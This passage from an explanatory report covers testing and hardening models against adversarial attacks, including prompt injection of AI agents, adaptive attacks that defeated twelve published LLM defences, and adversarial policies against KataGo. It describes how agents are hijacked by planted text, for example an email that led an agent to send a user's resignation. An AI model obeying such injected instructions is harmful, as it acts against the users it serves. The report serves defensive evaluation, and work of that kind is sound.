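| Llama-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 0.8% | 2.5% | 12.5% | 29.9% |
| Llama-8B, PIPETTE | 0.4% | 0% | 2.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, original | 17.7% | 40.0% | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 0.5% | 15.0% | 30.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 92.8% |
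| GPT-OSS-20B, original | 47.3% | 50.0% | 92.5% | 50.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 2.2% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 49.5% |

On Qwen3.6-27B, static, ready-made attacks succeed about 0.5% of the time against both SecOPD and PIPETTE. But the genetic search, which combines and rewrites its most promising texts, succeeds six times as often against SecOPD as against PIPETTE. A company that tested only with static attacks would think the two defences were equally safe.

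PIPETTE also didn't reduce Qwen3-4B's benign utility, which went from 61.9% to 64.9%, though a difference of three tasks out of 97 is too small to count as a real gain. When Llama-8B was trained simply to imitate clean responses to PIPETTE's attacks, its benign utility fell from 40.2% to 29.9%, so the low number of hijacked tasks in that setup may be partly because the agent does less. Under the two searches, the PIPETTE version of Qwen3.6-27B completed the user's task 87.5 to 90% of the time, compared with 97.5% for the original.

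The adaptive attacks were probably not very strong. Both used a 4-billion-parameter model to write the texts. The tree search also did worse against the original Llama-8B than the ready-made attacks did on average, although the tasks were different. He and colleagues acknowledge that attacks with a larger budget may succeed more often. They also trained the attacker only once, against the original model, so it had no chance to find weaknesses that appeared during hardening.

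A company buying an agent therefore learns little from the number of successful attacks in the agent's training alone. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* suggests asking how many distinct techniques the testing covered, how the agent fared against an attacker with hundreds of attempts, and how often it still finished its work.

### Whether GPT-Red avoids the repetition

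GPT-Red's design addresses much of the problem. A trick stops earning rewards once the defenders learn to resist it, and during self-play Wallace and colleagues saw the attacker's success rate dip and recover as the attacker moved to new approaches. In He and colleagues' experiment, PISmith and RL-Hammer faced a target that never changed, so they had no such pressure to find new attacks. Using many defenders also makes a single universal attack less likely to keep working, and using many kinds of task should make the attacker rely less on the quirks of a particular tool.

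However, the evidence for variety is mostly indirect. Wallace and colleagues based their report of strong diversity on reading examples, not counting strategies. In the test with nine defenders, attacks on one model often failed on another, but that could happen even with a shared strategy if each attack depended on wording that suited its target. GPT-Red also began as GPT-5.5 and trained against OpenAI's own models, which may share weaknesses that this training did not expose. It trained less on images, attacks spread over several messages, and attempts to obtain harmful content, so it probably covers those areas less well.

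OpenAI could apply He and colleagues' measure to GPT-Red's attacks to see whether the number of strategies keeps growing as training continues. A more direct check would be to train an unrelated attacker against GPT-5.6 and count how many of that attacker's successful strategies GPT-Red had already found.

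## Testing a hardened model before and after release

In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from about one in 2,000 to nearly one in two, depending largely on how closely the attacks resembled those in the model's training. Any company that tests its own hardened model can get a similar spread, so it has to choose the tests, and the results it will accept, before it sees any figures.

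### A validation procedure

These steps suit the office manager's invoice agent and, with small changes, a credit or fraud model.

1. Write down the threat model. For the invoice agent, the attacker might be an outsider who can alter the text of one invoice, gets 100 attempts, and succeeds if money leaves the account.
2. Set a release threshold for each kind of failure and for ordinary performance.
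3. Divide the attacks by type as well as by example, and keep some types out of training.
4. Run static attacks, including every attack that worked on earlier versions.
5. Run adaptive attacks on the finished model, with the knowledge and number of attempts that the threat model allows.
6. Measure ordinary performance on the same version of the model.
7. Release the model only if it meets every threshold. If developers retrain it on the attacks that worked, put new attacks in the test.

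The thresholds should depend on the harm. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, reports that five planted tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to steal and delete the user's largest files. An average over tasks this different is a poor measure of the risk. A company might tolerate some stray emails but almost no wrongful payments.

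Developers who set thresholds late may be tempted to keep testing until the model passes. Suppose a model must complete 300 tests without a failure. A model that fails 1% of individual tests has about a 5% chance of passing. If the developers make a trivial change after each failed round and run 300 new tests, the model has about a 40% chance of passing within ten rounds.

Static attacks take few resources to run and allow a fair comparison between versions, but they can miss most of the risk. The same NIST tests used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, which resisted known attacks better than its predecessor did. Red-teamers developed new attacks on some office tasks and tried them on others they had set aside. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel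 and messaging tasks, even though the red-teamers hadn't designed them for those tasks.

Tests of ordinary performance need difficult harmless cases as well as easy ones. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that detect prompt injection, has a separate set of 1,472 difficult harmless inputs. For the invoice agent, such an input might be a supplier's polite request to be paid quickly.

### Why training attacks make a poor test

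Suppose a company has 1,000 attacks written from 20 templates. If it picks 200 at random for testing, each template will supply about 40 training examples and 10 test examples. The model can then pass by learning the templates. If the company instead trains on 16 templates and tests on the other four, the result shows whether the model has learned anything more general.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measures how much random splits inflate the scores of detectors that look for malicious prompts in a language model's internal activations. Across 18 data sets, random splits gave AUCs 8.0 to 16.5 points higher than tests on a data set the detector had never seen. Between 28 and 44% of the most influential features were shortcuts that depended on the data set, and a separate classifier could identify a prompt's source with 96.6% accuracy, so the detectors had partly learned where attacks came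 from. Alatawi's hardened intrusion detectors could have benefited from similar clues. Training on gradient attacks gave Niewzwaag and colleagues' lending models little extra protection against random corruption.

Held-out tests can vary the subject or the format. *PIDS-Bench* separates the two because they cause different errors. New subjects, such as medicine or finance, reveal gaps in what a detector has learned about content, while new formats mostly make it flag harmless text.

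The tester also has to use the same detector cut-off for every test set. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation that applies one fixed cut-off, with a low false-alarm rate, to data sets kept out of training. Choosing the best cut-off for each test set would give better figures, but a company can't do that once the detector is in use because it doesn't know which attack is coming.

### Masked gradients and AutoAttack

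Even a held-out test makes a model look more robust than it is if the attack is too weak. In research on images, this usually happened because of masked gradients, which hide a model's weaknesses from attacks that rely on gradients, such as projected gradient descent (PGD).

The small fraud model shows how this happens. Suppose its developer adds a step that rounds every input to the nearest 0.1. The thief's payment, with inputs (0.4, 0.3, 0.2), still scores 0.6. But the gradient is now zero almost everywhere, as with decision trees, so PGD has no direction to follow and would probably fail to find a change that gets the payment through. The altered payment (0.2, 0.5, 0) still scores −0.1 and goes through, and a tester can find it by computing the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there.

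In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Using attacks adapted to each defence, they broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. The other two were both forms of adversarial training.

Some warning signs of a faulty test are easy to check for. A multi-step attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack, and an attacker who can see inside the model should do at least as well as one who can't. An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, because the thief could replace the whole record with an honest customer's, so an unlimited attack that fails is probably broken.

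Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, RobustBench's standard test, in 2020. It counts an input as robust only if all four attacks fail. Three attacks use gradients in different ways. The fourth, Square Attack, uses none, so masking gradients doesn't stop it. The gradient attacks adjust their step sizes automatically, which makes it harder for a tester to weaken them by accident. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

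AutoAttack is a fixed procedure, and an attack adapted to a particular model can do better, as one did against a leading RobustBench entry. AutoAttack also needs numeric inputs, and language models have no equally reliable automatic test.

### Twelve language-model defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that research on language models repeated an old mistake, with most developers testing their defences on fixed lists of known attacks or with general-purpose searches not tailored to the defence. The researchers, many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks.

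The researchers used four kinds of attack: gradient methods, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, a genetic search, and attacks written by people. For each defence, they chose the kind they thought most likely to work. The human attackers came from an online competition with more than 500 participants. The researchers gave the attacks plenty of computation and checked the successful ones by hand, so that errors in automatic scoring wouldn't inflate the results.

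| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate of automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training the model on attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
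| Check that the attacker doesn't know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |
| | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

Several of these defenses had looked nearly perfect against static attacks, which succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign.

Three defences trained the language model itself: StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and Circuit Breakers, a method for resisting jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues blame these defences' failure on training attacks that were weak or fixed in advance. They note that in work on images, training gave real protection only when developers recomputed the attacks as the model changed, and then only against similar attacks. Newer methods such as SecPO and GPT-Red are closer to that standard. But stronger training attacks don't guarantee protection, since Data Sentinel's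 detector also failed even though its developers had trained it to withstand adaptive attacks.

The human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of a selected group of scenarios, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares one program with many people, so it doesn't mean a typical person would beat the search. The result still suggests that a company should include human red-teamers in step 5 and tell them how the defence works.

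The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested different defences on different tasks. They also don't show what an attack costs. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, and they don't count it as secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can defeat it in a day. That is a sensible standard for a defence presented as robust. But a company might still benefit from a defence that makes an attack on a €4,800 payment cost €10,000, provided the attacker can't reuse the result on other companies.

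Human attackers have also beaten later models. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people to attack 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, though some failed far more often than others. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, but the reverse was less common. A company with few attacks of its own could therefore start with those that beat the most robust models.

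### What a test without failures proves

If a model fails each test independently with probability p, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result can't rule out at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a hardened model passes all of n randomly drawn tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A model that passes 300 tests without a failure could therefore still fail in about one case in 100. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a company needs about 3,000 tests without a failure.

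The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios are treated as independent tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.3%.

A release rule can permit a few failures if the company runs more tests. To conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the company needs 299 tests with no failures, 473 with one, or 628 with two. It has to choose the number of tests beforehand, because adding tests after each failure would lower the confidence below 95%.

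Near-copies of the same attack provide less evidence than independent tests. Suppose the 300 tests consist of ten tricks, each in 30 wordings. A standard correction gives the effective number of tests as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of wordings per trick and ρ measures how closely the results for one trick agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical results. With ρ = 0.2, the 300 tests are worth about 44, and a perfect score allows a failure rate of nearly 7%. With ρ = 1 they are worth only ten, and the limit is 26%.

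These limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, says 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee safety from someone with a more sophisticated approach. The formula would put the model's failure rate below 0.05%, but that limit wouldn't cover a new method of attack.

### Why repeated attempts are not independent

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 3.8%, 100 attempts give the 98% chance mentioned earlier.

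Measured rates usually rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The table compares them with predictions based on the success rate of a single attempt. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol from Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat and are from tests in which the model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards.

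| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If each attempt on scenario i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the overall success rate after k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ across scenarios. For a given average pᵢ, this rate is highest when all scenarios are equally vulnerable.

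A simple version of this explanation fits Opus 4.5 well. If attacks never work in 39% of scenarios and have a 7.7% chance of success per attempt in the other 61%, the overall success rate is 4.7% after one attempt and 33.6% after ten, which matches the measurements. After 100 attempts it is 61%, close to the measured 63%. Other mixtures would fit too, but all would have to include many scenarios in which nearly every attempt fails. In the simple version, an attack is almost certain to succeed within 100 attempts in each vulnerable scenario, so a company should restrict what the agent may do in those scenarios.

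Correlation can also increase the risk. An adaptive attacker learns from failed attempts, so the fiftieth may have a better chance than the first. Once an attack works on one company's agent, it may work on every company that uses the same model. If 1,000 companies each had an independent 1% chance of a loss in a given month, about ten would have one that month. If they shared a weakness, there might be no losses for months and then hundreds at once.

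### Keeping a model hardened after release

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company maintained the agent in its Atlas web browser. An attacker model similar to GPT-Red, trained by reinforcement learning, tested planted texts on a simulation of the current agent and revised them. When the attacker found a new class of attack, OpenAI trained an updated agent, concentrating on attacks that the current one failed to resist. Engineers also used records of the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards. OpenAI then released the updated agent and kept searching for new attacks.

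One attack found this way was an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. By December 2025 OpenAI had given all Atlas users an agent trained on new attacks. The company could put techniques from real attacks through the same cycle. Its attacker could read reasoning that OpenAI hides from users, which gave it an advantage over outsiders. OpenAI gave no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped.

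OpenAI expects that prompt injection will never be fully solved. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher quoted in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), doubts that finding and fixing failures changes the underlying problem. He wants clearer limits on what agents may do and whose instructions they follow. Even so, regular retraining is worthwhile if it fixes weaknesses before criminals find them.

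Retraining can also bring back an old weakness, so developers should keep every attack that has worked and rerun them all on each new version. Each attack needs more than one run because an agent may respond differently to the same text. If an attack used to succeed 20% of the time, an agent that hasn't improved will still resist it 80% of the time. The attack must fail 14 times in a row to show an improvement at the usual 5% significance level, since 0.8¹⁴ is about 4%. These reruns only check for old weaknesses, so each release also needs to be tested on new held-out attacks.

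A fraud model can get worse even if it doesn't change. Suppose a model catches 90% of fraud in January. By June, a new scheme makes up a fifth of all fraud. If the model catches 30% of the new fraud and still catches 90% of the rest, its overall rate falls to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. To estimate this kind of decline before release, developers can train on older payments and test on the most recent ones. A random split would put the new scheme in both sets and hide the decline.

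After release, the bank may not notice the decline for some time, because customers can take weeks to report a fraudulent payment and a loan may not default for a year or more. Investigators can check a random sample of approved payments sooner, and check more if the model's scores or inputs change suddenly. The bank then adds new fraud cases, and altered versions of them, to the training data.

### Controls outside the model

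Some attacks will succeed, so companies also need limits that don't depend on the model's decisions. The accounting software could let the invoice agent pay only suppliers on an approved list, and only up to a set amount. A planted instruction might still cause the agent to try to send €4,800 to a new account, but the software would block the payment.

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* recommends controls of this type after its red team spent six months attacking agents. The team advises companies to restrict who can use an agent and to give it no more access than that user has. It also advises them to run the agent's programs in an isolated environment, block network connections unless the task needs them, and keep passwords where the agent can't read them. The team often got past safety instructions given to a model, and past second models that checked the first. Network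 limits slowed the team down, but it could still obtain passwords through the chat window if the agent had access to them. This is a vendor's account and gives no success rates, but its main advice is ordinary security practice.

Atlas asks the user to confirm consequential actions such as purchases and emails, and has a logged-out mode in which the agent works without access to the user's accounts. Confirmation helps only if the user can spot the problem. If an attacker has replaced the account number on a genuine invoice, a confirmation message that shows the supplier's name and the right amount will look correct. The software should compare the account number with the one on file and warn of any difference. People who have to confirm dozens of routine payments a day may also stop reading the messages, so a company might require confirmation only for new payees and large amounts.

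A company should test the model with and without these controls to find out whether the model or the controls provide the protection. According to VentureBeat, safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. That is still far too high for an agent that can make payments. For Opus 5 without safeguards, Anthropic reports attack success rates of 3.70% with extended thinking and 4.30% without it. These figures appear to come from the same browser test in which no attack succeeded with safeguards on. If so, the perfect result depended on the safeguards, and a company that used only the model in its own software couldn't count on it.

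Willison still advises against using an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. For the invoice agent, delaying each payment would give someone time to cancel it before the money leaves the bank.

### What laws and supervisors require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Developers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to certain attacks, including adversarial examples. The article sets no minimum robust accuracy and doesn't require adversarial training, so developers have to justify their own choice of tests and thresholds.

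The Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those that detect financial fraud. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. The European Commission still has to issue guidelines on several requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026 R2* (2026).

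In the United States, NIST's voluntary taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, by Vassilev and colleagues, gives companies a common vocabulary for attacks and defences. This helps them write a threat model, but the taxonomy doesn't set a pass mark for models.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They advise banks to usually validate a model before first using it, to test it on data from outside the training sample and from later periods, and to monitor it once it is in use. They also say that independent experts should be able to challenge the developers and get changes made, and that banks should validate models bought from vendors.

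The guidance's passages on testing, validation and monitoring don't mention deliberate attacks. A bank could still apply them to an applicant who adjusts a stated income until the model approves the application, because they recommend finding a model's limitations and checking its results against real outcomes. The guidance isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act against unsafe practices or violations of the law.

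The guidance covers conventional credit and fraud models but excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call new and rapidly evolving. A bank therefore has to rely on its general risk controls for an agent that pays invoices. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the version from the regulator of national banks, adds that the agencies planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including agents. MeriTalk reports that NIST, which is developing guidelines and evaluation methods, has also asked companies how they measure and improve the security of agents.

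## Why hardened models still fail

Retraining a model on each new attack should eventually make it safe if the model learns a general rule from the examples or developers can collect an example of every attack. Experiments with board games, photographs and language models suggest that developers can't count on either.

### Learning the attacks without learning the rule

The clearest evidence comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's by surrounding them. Go ought to suit adversarial training. The rules are fixed, an attacker can only make legal moves, and nobody disputes who won. In other settings, an altered photograph may no longer show the cat in its label, and two managers may disagree about a refund. Becoming more robust also shouldn't make a Go program worse at ordinary play, because every opponent it meets is trying to beat it.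 Go therefore tests the method itself, since developers can't blame a failure there on wrong labels or a vague goal.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself and plays far better than any person. It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations, measured in visits per move. It is already superhuman at about 64 visits. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained an attacker that could beat KataGo even when KataGo used ten million visits. When KataGo used 4,096, the attacker won 97% of games, although amateurs easily beat the attacker.

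In the cyclic attack, the attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo misjudges whether the ring is safe and loses the whole ring. One of the researchers learned to carry out the attack by hand, and a novice can learn to defend against it from a short explanation.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The attackers could query the Go program's network but not read its weights.

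KataGo's developer had already added one defence. From December 2022, a small share of the program's practice games, at first 0.08%, began from positions typical of the cyclic attack. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further, using 8% as much computation as the defence, and its win rate rose from zero to 92%. In February 2024, the developer added positions from the new attacks to the practice games. Another attacker, whose attacks tended to involve a larger, oblong ring, still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

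Without using a ring, one attacker led KataGo to give away two stones for nothing in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped KataGo from recapturing. The attacker won 91% of games when KataGo's search was limited to 512 visits, but it was less successful when KataGo searched further.

For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Given enough search, each new version lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. But the last attacker won 42% of games against the final version at 65,536 visits. A separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the computation used to train the hardened program. It won only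 4% at 4,096 visits, so the training had made the program harder to beat. Nearly all the successful attacks still used a ring. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but a person would find them all about equally easy to handle.

The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and so might fail to recognise a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer, which can relate any two points on the board directly. It reached professional strength, but at 65,536 visits it lost 78% of games to an attacker trained against it. Even the original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

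The researchers suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that practises against itself seldom meets an unfamiliar style. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) later trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. One was convolutional, and the other mixed convolutional and transformer layers. In 720 games that began with a ring already on the board, the original attacker succeeded 70.44% of the time against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. The convolutional network had never trained by self-play, so self-play can't be the whole cause, although strong human players may seldom build such rings either.

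The mixed design clearly helped against that attacker. But Ju and colleagues didn't train a new attacker against it, and the other defences had also seemed to work until someone trained new attackers against them. KataGo has since released its own transformer network. The Go analysis service AI Sensei reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights in its announcement, *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. Stronger play is weak evidence of robustness, since KataGo was already superhuman when it lost to an attacker that amateurs could beat.

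More varied attacks might still solve the problem. Defending against any one fixed attack took little computation, so a large enough collection could perhaps cover them all. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defence. Tseng and colleagues suggest faster ways to generate attacks, such as latent adversarial training, and practice against a population of different opponents, but they tested neither. A company hardening an invoice agent has a more difficult task, because its attackers aren't limited to legal moves and thousands of training attacks may repeat a few strategies.

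### Useful patterns that an attacker can change

A model can also fail because it relies on patterns that really do predict the answer but are easy to alter. Researchers call any measurable pattern in an input a feature. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature φ is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[ y · φ(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero.

It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst permitted change:

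E[ min over δ in S of y · φ(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero.

A feature that meets only the first condition is non-robust. In the example from Tsipras and colleagues, the strong input matches the label 90% of the time, so its average agreement is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An attacker with a budget of 0.6 can lower this to 0.2, which is still positive. Each weak input has an average agreement of 0.3, which the same attacker can push to −0.3. A lender's data contain both robust and non-robust features. A repayment record held by a credit bureau is hard to change, while the stated purpose of a loan may predict default quite well until applicants learn which answer to give.

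In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues argued that non-robust features explain much of the weakness of image models. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one experiment, they altered each training photograph slightly so that a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, which became its new label. A photograph that still looked like a dog might be labelled "ship". A new network trained only on these pictures classified 62.0% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The visible content had no connection with the new labels, so the network must have learned from the alterations, which therefore contained patterns that also occur in real photographs.

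The 2026 paper adds that some attacks don't use such patterns but exploit accidental blind spots in one particular trained network, which Crawford and colleagues call adversarial bugs. To tell the two apart, they trained four more copies of each network from different random starting weights. An attack that uses a pattern in the data should affect every copy, while one that exploits a blind spot should affect only the network under attack. Their score is near 0 if the copies hardly react to an altered image, and about 1 if they treat the original and the altered image as no more alike than two real photographs from different classes.

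The table counts a successful attack as a blind spot if it scores below 0.10. This cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, since many attacks fall in between. The attacks had to produce a chosen wrong answer, which is harder than causing just any error, so the accuracies are higher than they would be on RobustBench.

| Training | Budget ε | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks that are blind spots |
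|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Weak attacks on the ordinary network mostly found blind spots, and stronger ones mostly changed features. The hardened network showed the same pattern at much larger budgets. Adversarial training raised the average change needed to manipulate the network's features from about 3/255 to 13/255. On a second collection, photographs of house numbers, it roughly doubled the required change. But an attacker who could exceed the developer's budget could still manipulate the features.

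Crawford and colleagues also tested sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a model to withstand the worst small change to its weights, rather than the worst change to its input as in adversarial training. SAM helps mainly against very small attacks. At ε = 1/255, it raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of blind spots among successful attacks from 64.3% to 27.8%. At 3/255, though, accuracy was only 7.5%. The SAM network's features were as easy to manipulate as those of the ordinary network.

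Cleaner training data helped only a little more. Following Ilyas and colleagues, Crawford and colleagues used a hardened network to build training images meant to contain only robust features. An ordinary network trained on these images kept 42.2% accuracy at ε = 3/255, compared with 3.7% after training on the original photographs. At 8/255 it kept 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Most of the successful attacks at that budget manipulated features, which suggests that the new network was again relying on fragile patterns. Crawford and colleagues explain that robust features can consist of many non-robust ones, so a data set can't ensure that a network uses only the robust kind.

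Blind spots are easier to deal with. The researchers designed attacks to fool one network without affecting its copies, then applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts to the attacked images. The network returned to the correct answer for 85.7% of these images, but for only 4.5% of images from an ordinary attack. An attacker who expected the random changes could probably do better. A lender could use a second model to catch errors caused by the first one's blind spots, but if both had learned to rely on stated income, a false income would fool them both.

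### Averages that hide weak protection

A hardened model may resist attacks on some classes of input much better than on others. In *To Be Robust or to Be Fair* (2021), Xu and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with PGD attacks at ε = 8/255. It recognised 93% of unaltered cars and 67% of attacked ones, but 65% of unaltered cats and 17% of attacked ones. The attack therefore succeeded on about 28% of the cars that the network would otherwise have recognised and about 74% of the cats.

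The network probably does worse on cats than on cars because cats resemble other animals in the data set, such as dogs, more closely than cars resemble anything else. Training that keeps the decision boundary well away from every training image leaves less room between similar classes, and the network may lose accuracy on the harder one. A shortage of cats can't explain the gap, since the data set has equal numbers of each class, and ordinary training didn't produce so wide a gap on unaltered photographs.

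Robust accuracy can also differ between groups of customers. Suppose 90% of a lender's applicants have salaries and 10% are self-employed, and its model has a robust accuracy of 80% for the salaried group and 30% for the self-employed group. The average is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%, the same as for a model with 75% for both groups. Honest self-employed applicants often report incomes that vary from year to year, which may look like altered figures. Hardening could then make the model refuse more of these honest applicants while still missing many dishonest ones.

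Hardening also shifted errors between classes in Niewzwaag and colleagues' credit models. Training on FGSM attacks made the transformer miss more defaulters, although its overall accuracy rose. To find out who is harmed, a lender has to measure wrongful refusals and missed defaults for each group of customers, with and without an attack.

A different training method can help. Xu and colleagues narrowed the gap between classes by giving more weight to those with poor results and adjusting how much protection the training demanded for each. A company could also combine adversarial training with the group method that Sagawa and colleagues studied:

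min over θ of max over g of E_g [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E_g is the average over customers in group g, so training concentrates on the group with the highest loss under attack. The company would still need named groups and reliable labels. More data in the same proportions may not close the gap, since Xu and colleagues found the gap in a balanced dataset.

### Hardened models as tools for attackers

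Hardening one model can make attacks on other models more effective. An attacker who can't see inside a target model can compute an attack on a substitute and try it on the target, hoping it transfers. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) assembled ordinary and hardened versions of 36 image networks to study how hardening affects whether attacks transfer.

Testing every pair would have taken too long, so they used four small networks as substitutes and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions. They computed attacks on 2,000 photographs from ImageNet with a budget of 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy. The figures for unaltered photographs are averages of the paper's results for individual targets.

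| Photographs | Ordinary targets | Hardened targets |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Attacked through ordinary substitutes | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Attacked through hardened substitutes | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Switching from ordinary to hardened substitutes lowered the accuracy of ordinary targets by a further 6.3 percentage points and that of hardened targets by a further 34.9 points. Hardened targets did better than ordinary ones against attacks from ordinary substitutes, but much worse against attacks from hardened substitutes. A company that tested its hardened model only with attacks computed on ordinary networks would therefore get a misleadingly good result.

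Robust features may explain why attacks that fool a hardened network also fool other networks. Awad and colleagues mapped which parts of a photograph influenced a hardened network and an ordinary one. For a picture of an ostrich, the hardened network relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied more on feather texture and patches of background. An attack that fools the hardened network has to disturb shapes that other networks also use. This fits Crawford and colleagues' finding that attacks on real features affect independently trained copies, but a few example pictures can't establish the cause.

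The attack budget was also eight times the 2/255 used to harden the networks, so the hardened targets faced far larger changes than they were trained to resist. But the effect doesn't seem to depend on this mismatch. Mądry and colleagues used the same budget for training and attack, and attacks computed on another hardened copy still did more damage than those computed on an ordinary one.

An attacker who knows the family of an ordinary target may do better with an ordinary substitute from that family than with a hardened one. Attacks computed on an ordinary DenseNet-121 cut the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet-201, a larger network of the same family, to 8.45%, while those from the hardened DenseNet-121 cut it to 11.95%. Ordinary substitutes also worked better in the related pairs of EfficientNets and vision transformers. Hardened substitutes have the greatest advantage when the attacker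 doesn't know the target's design, or when the target is itself hardened.

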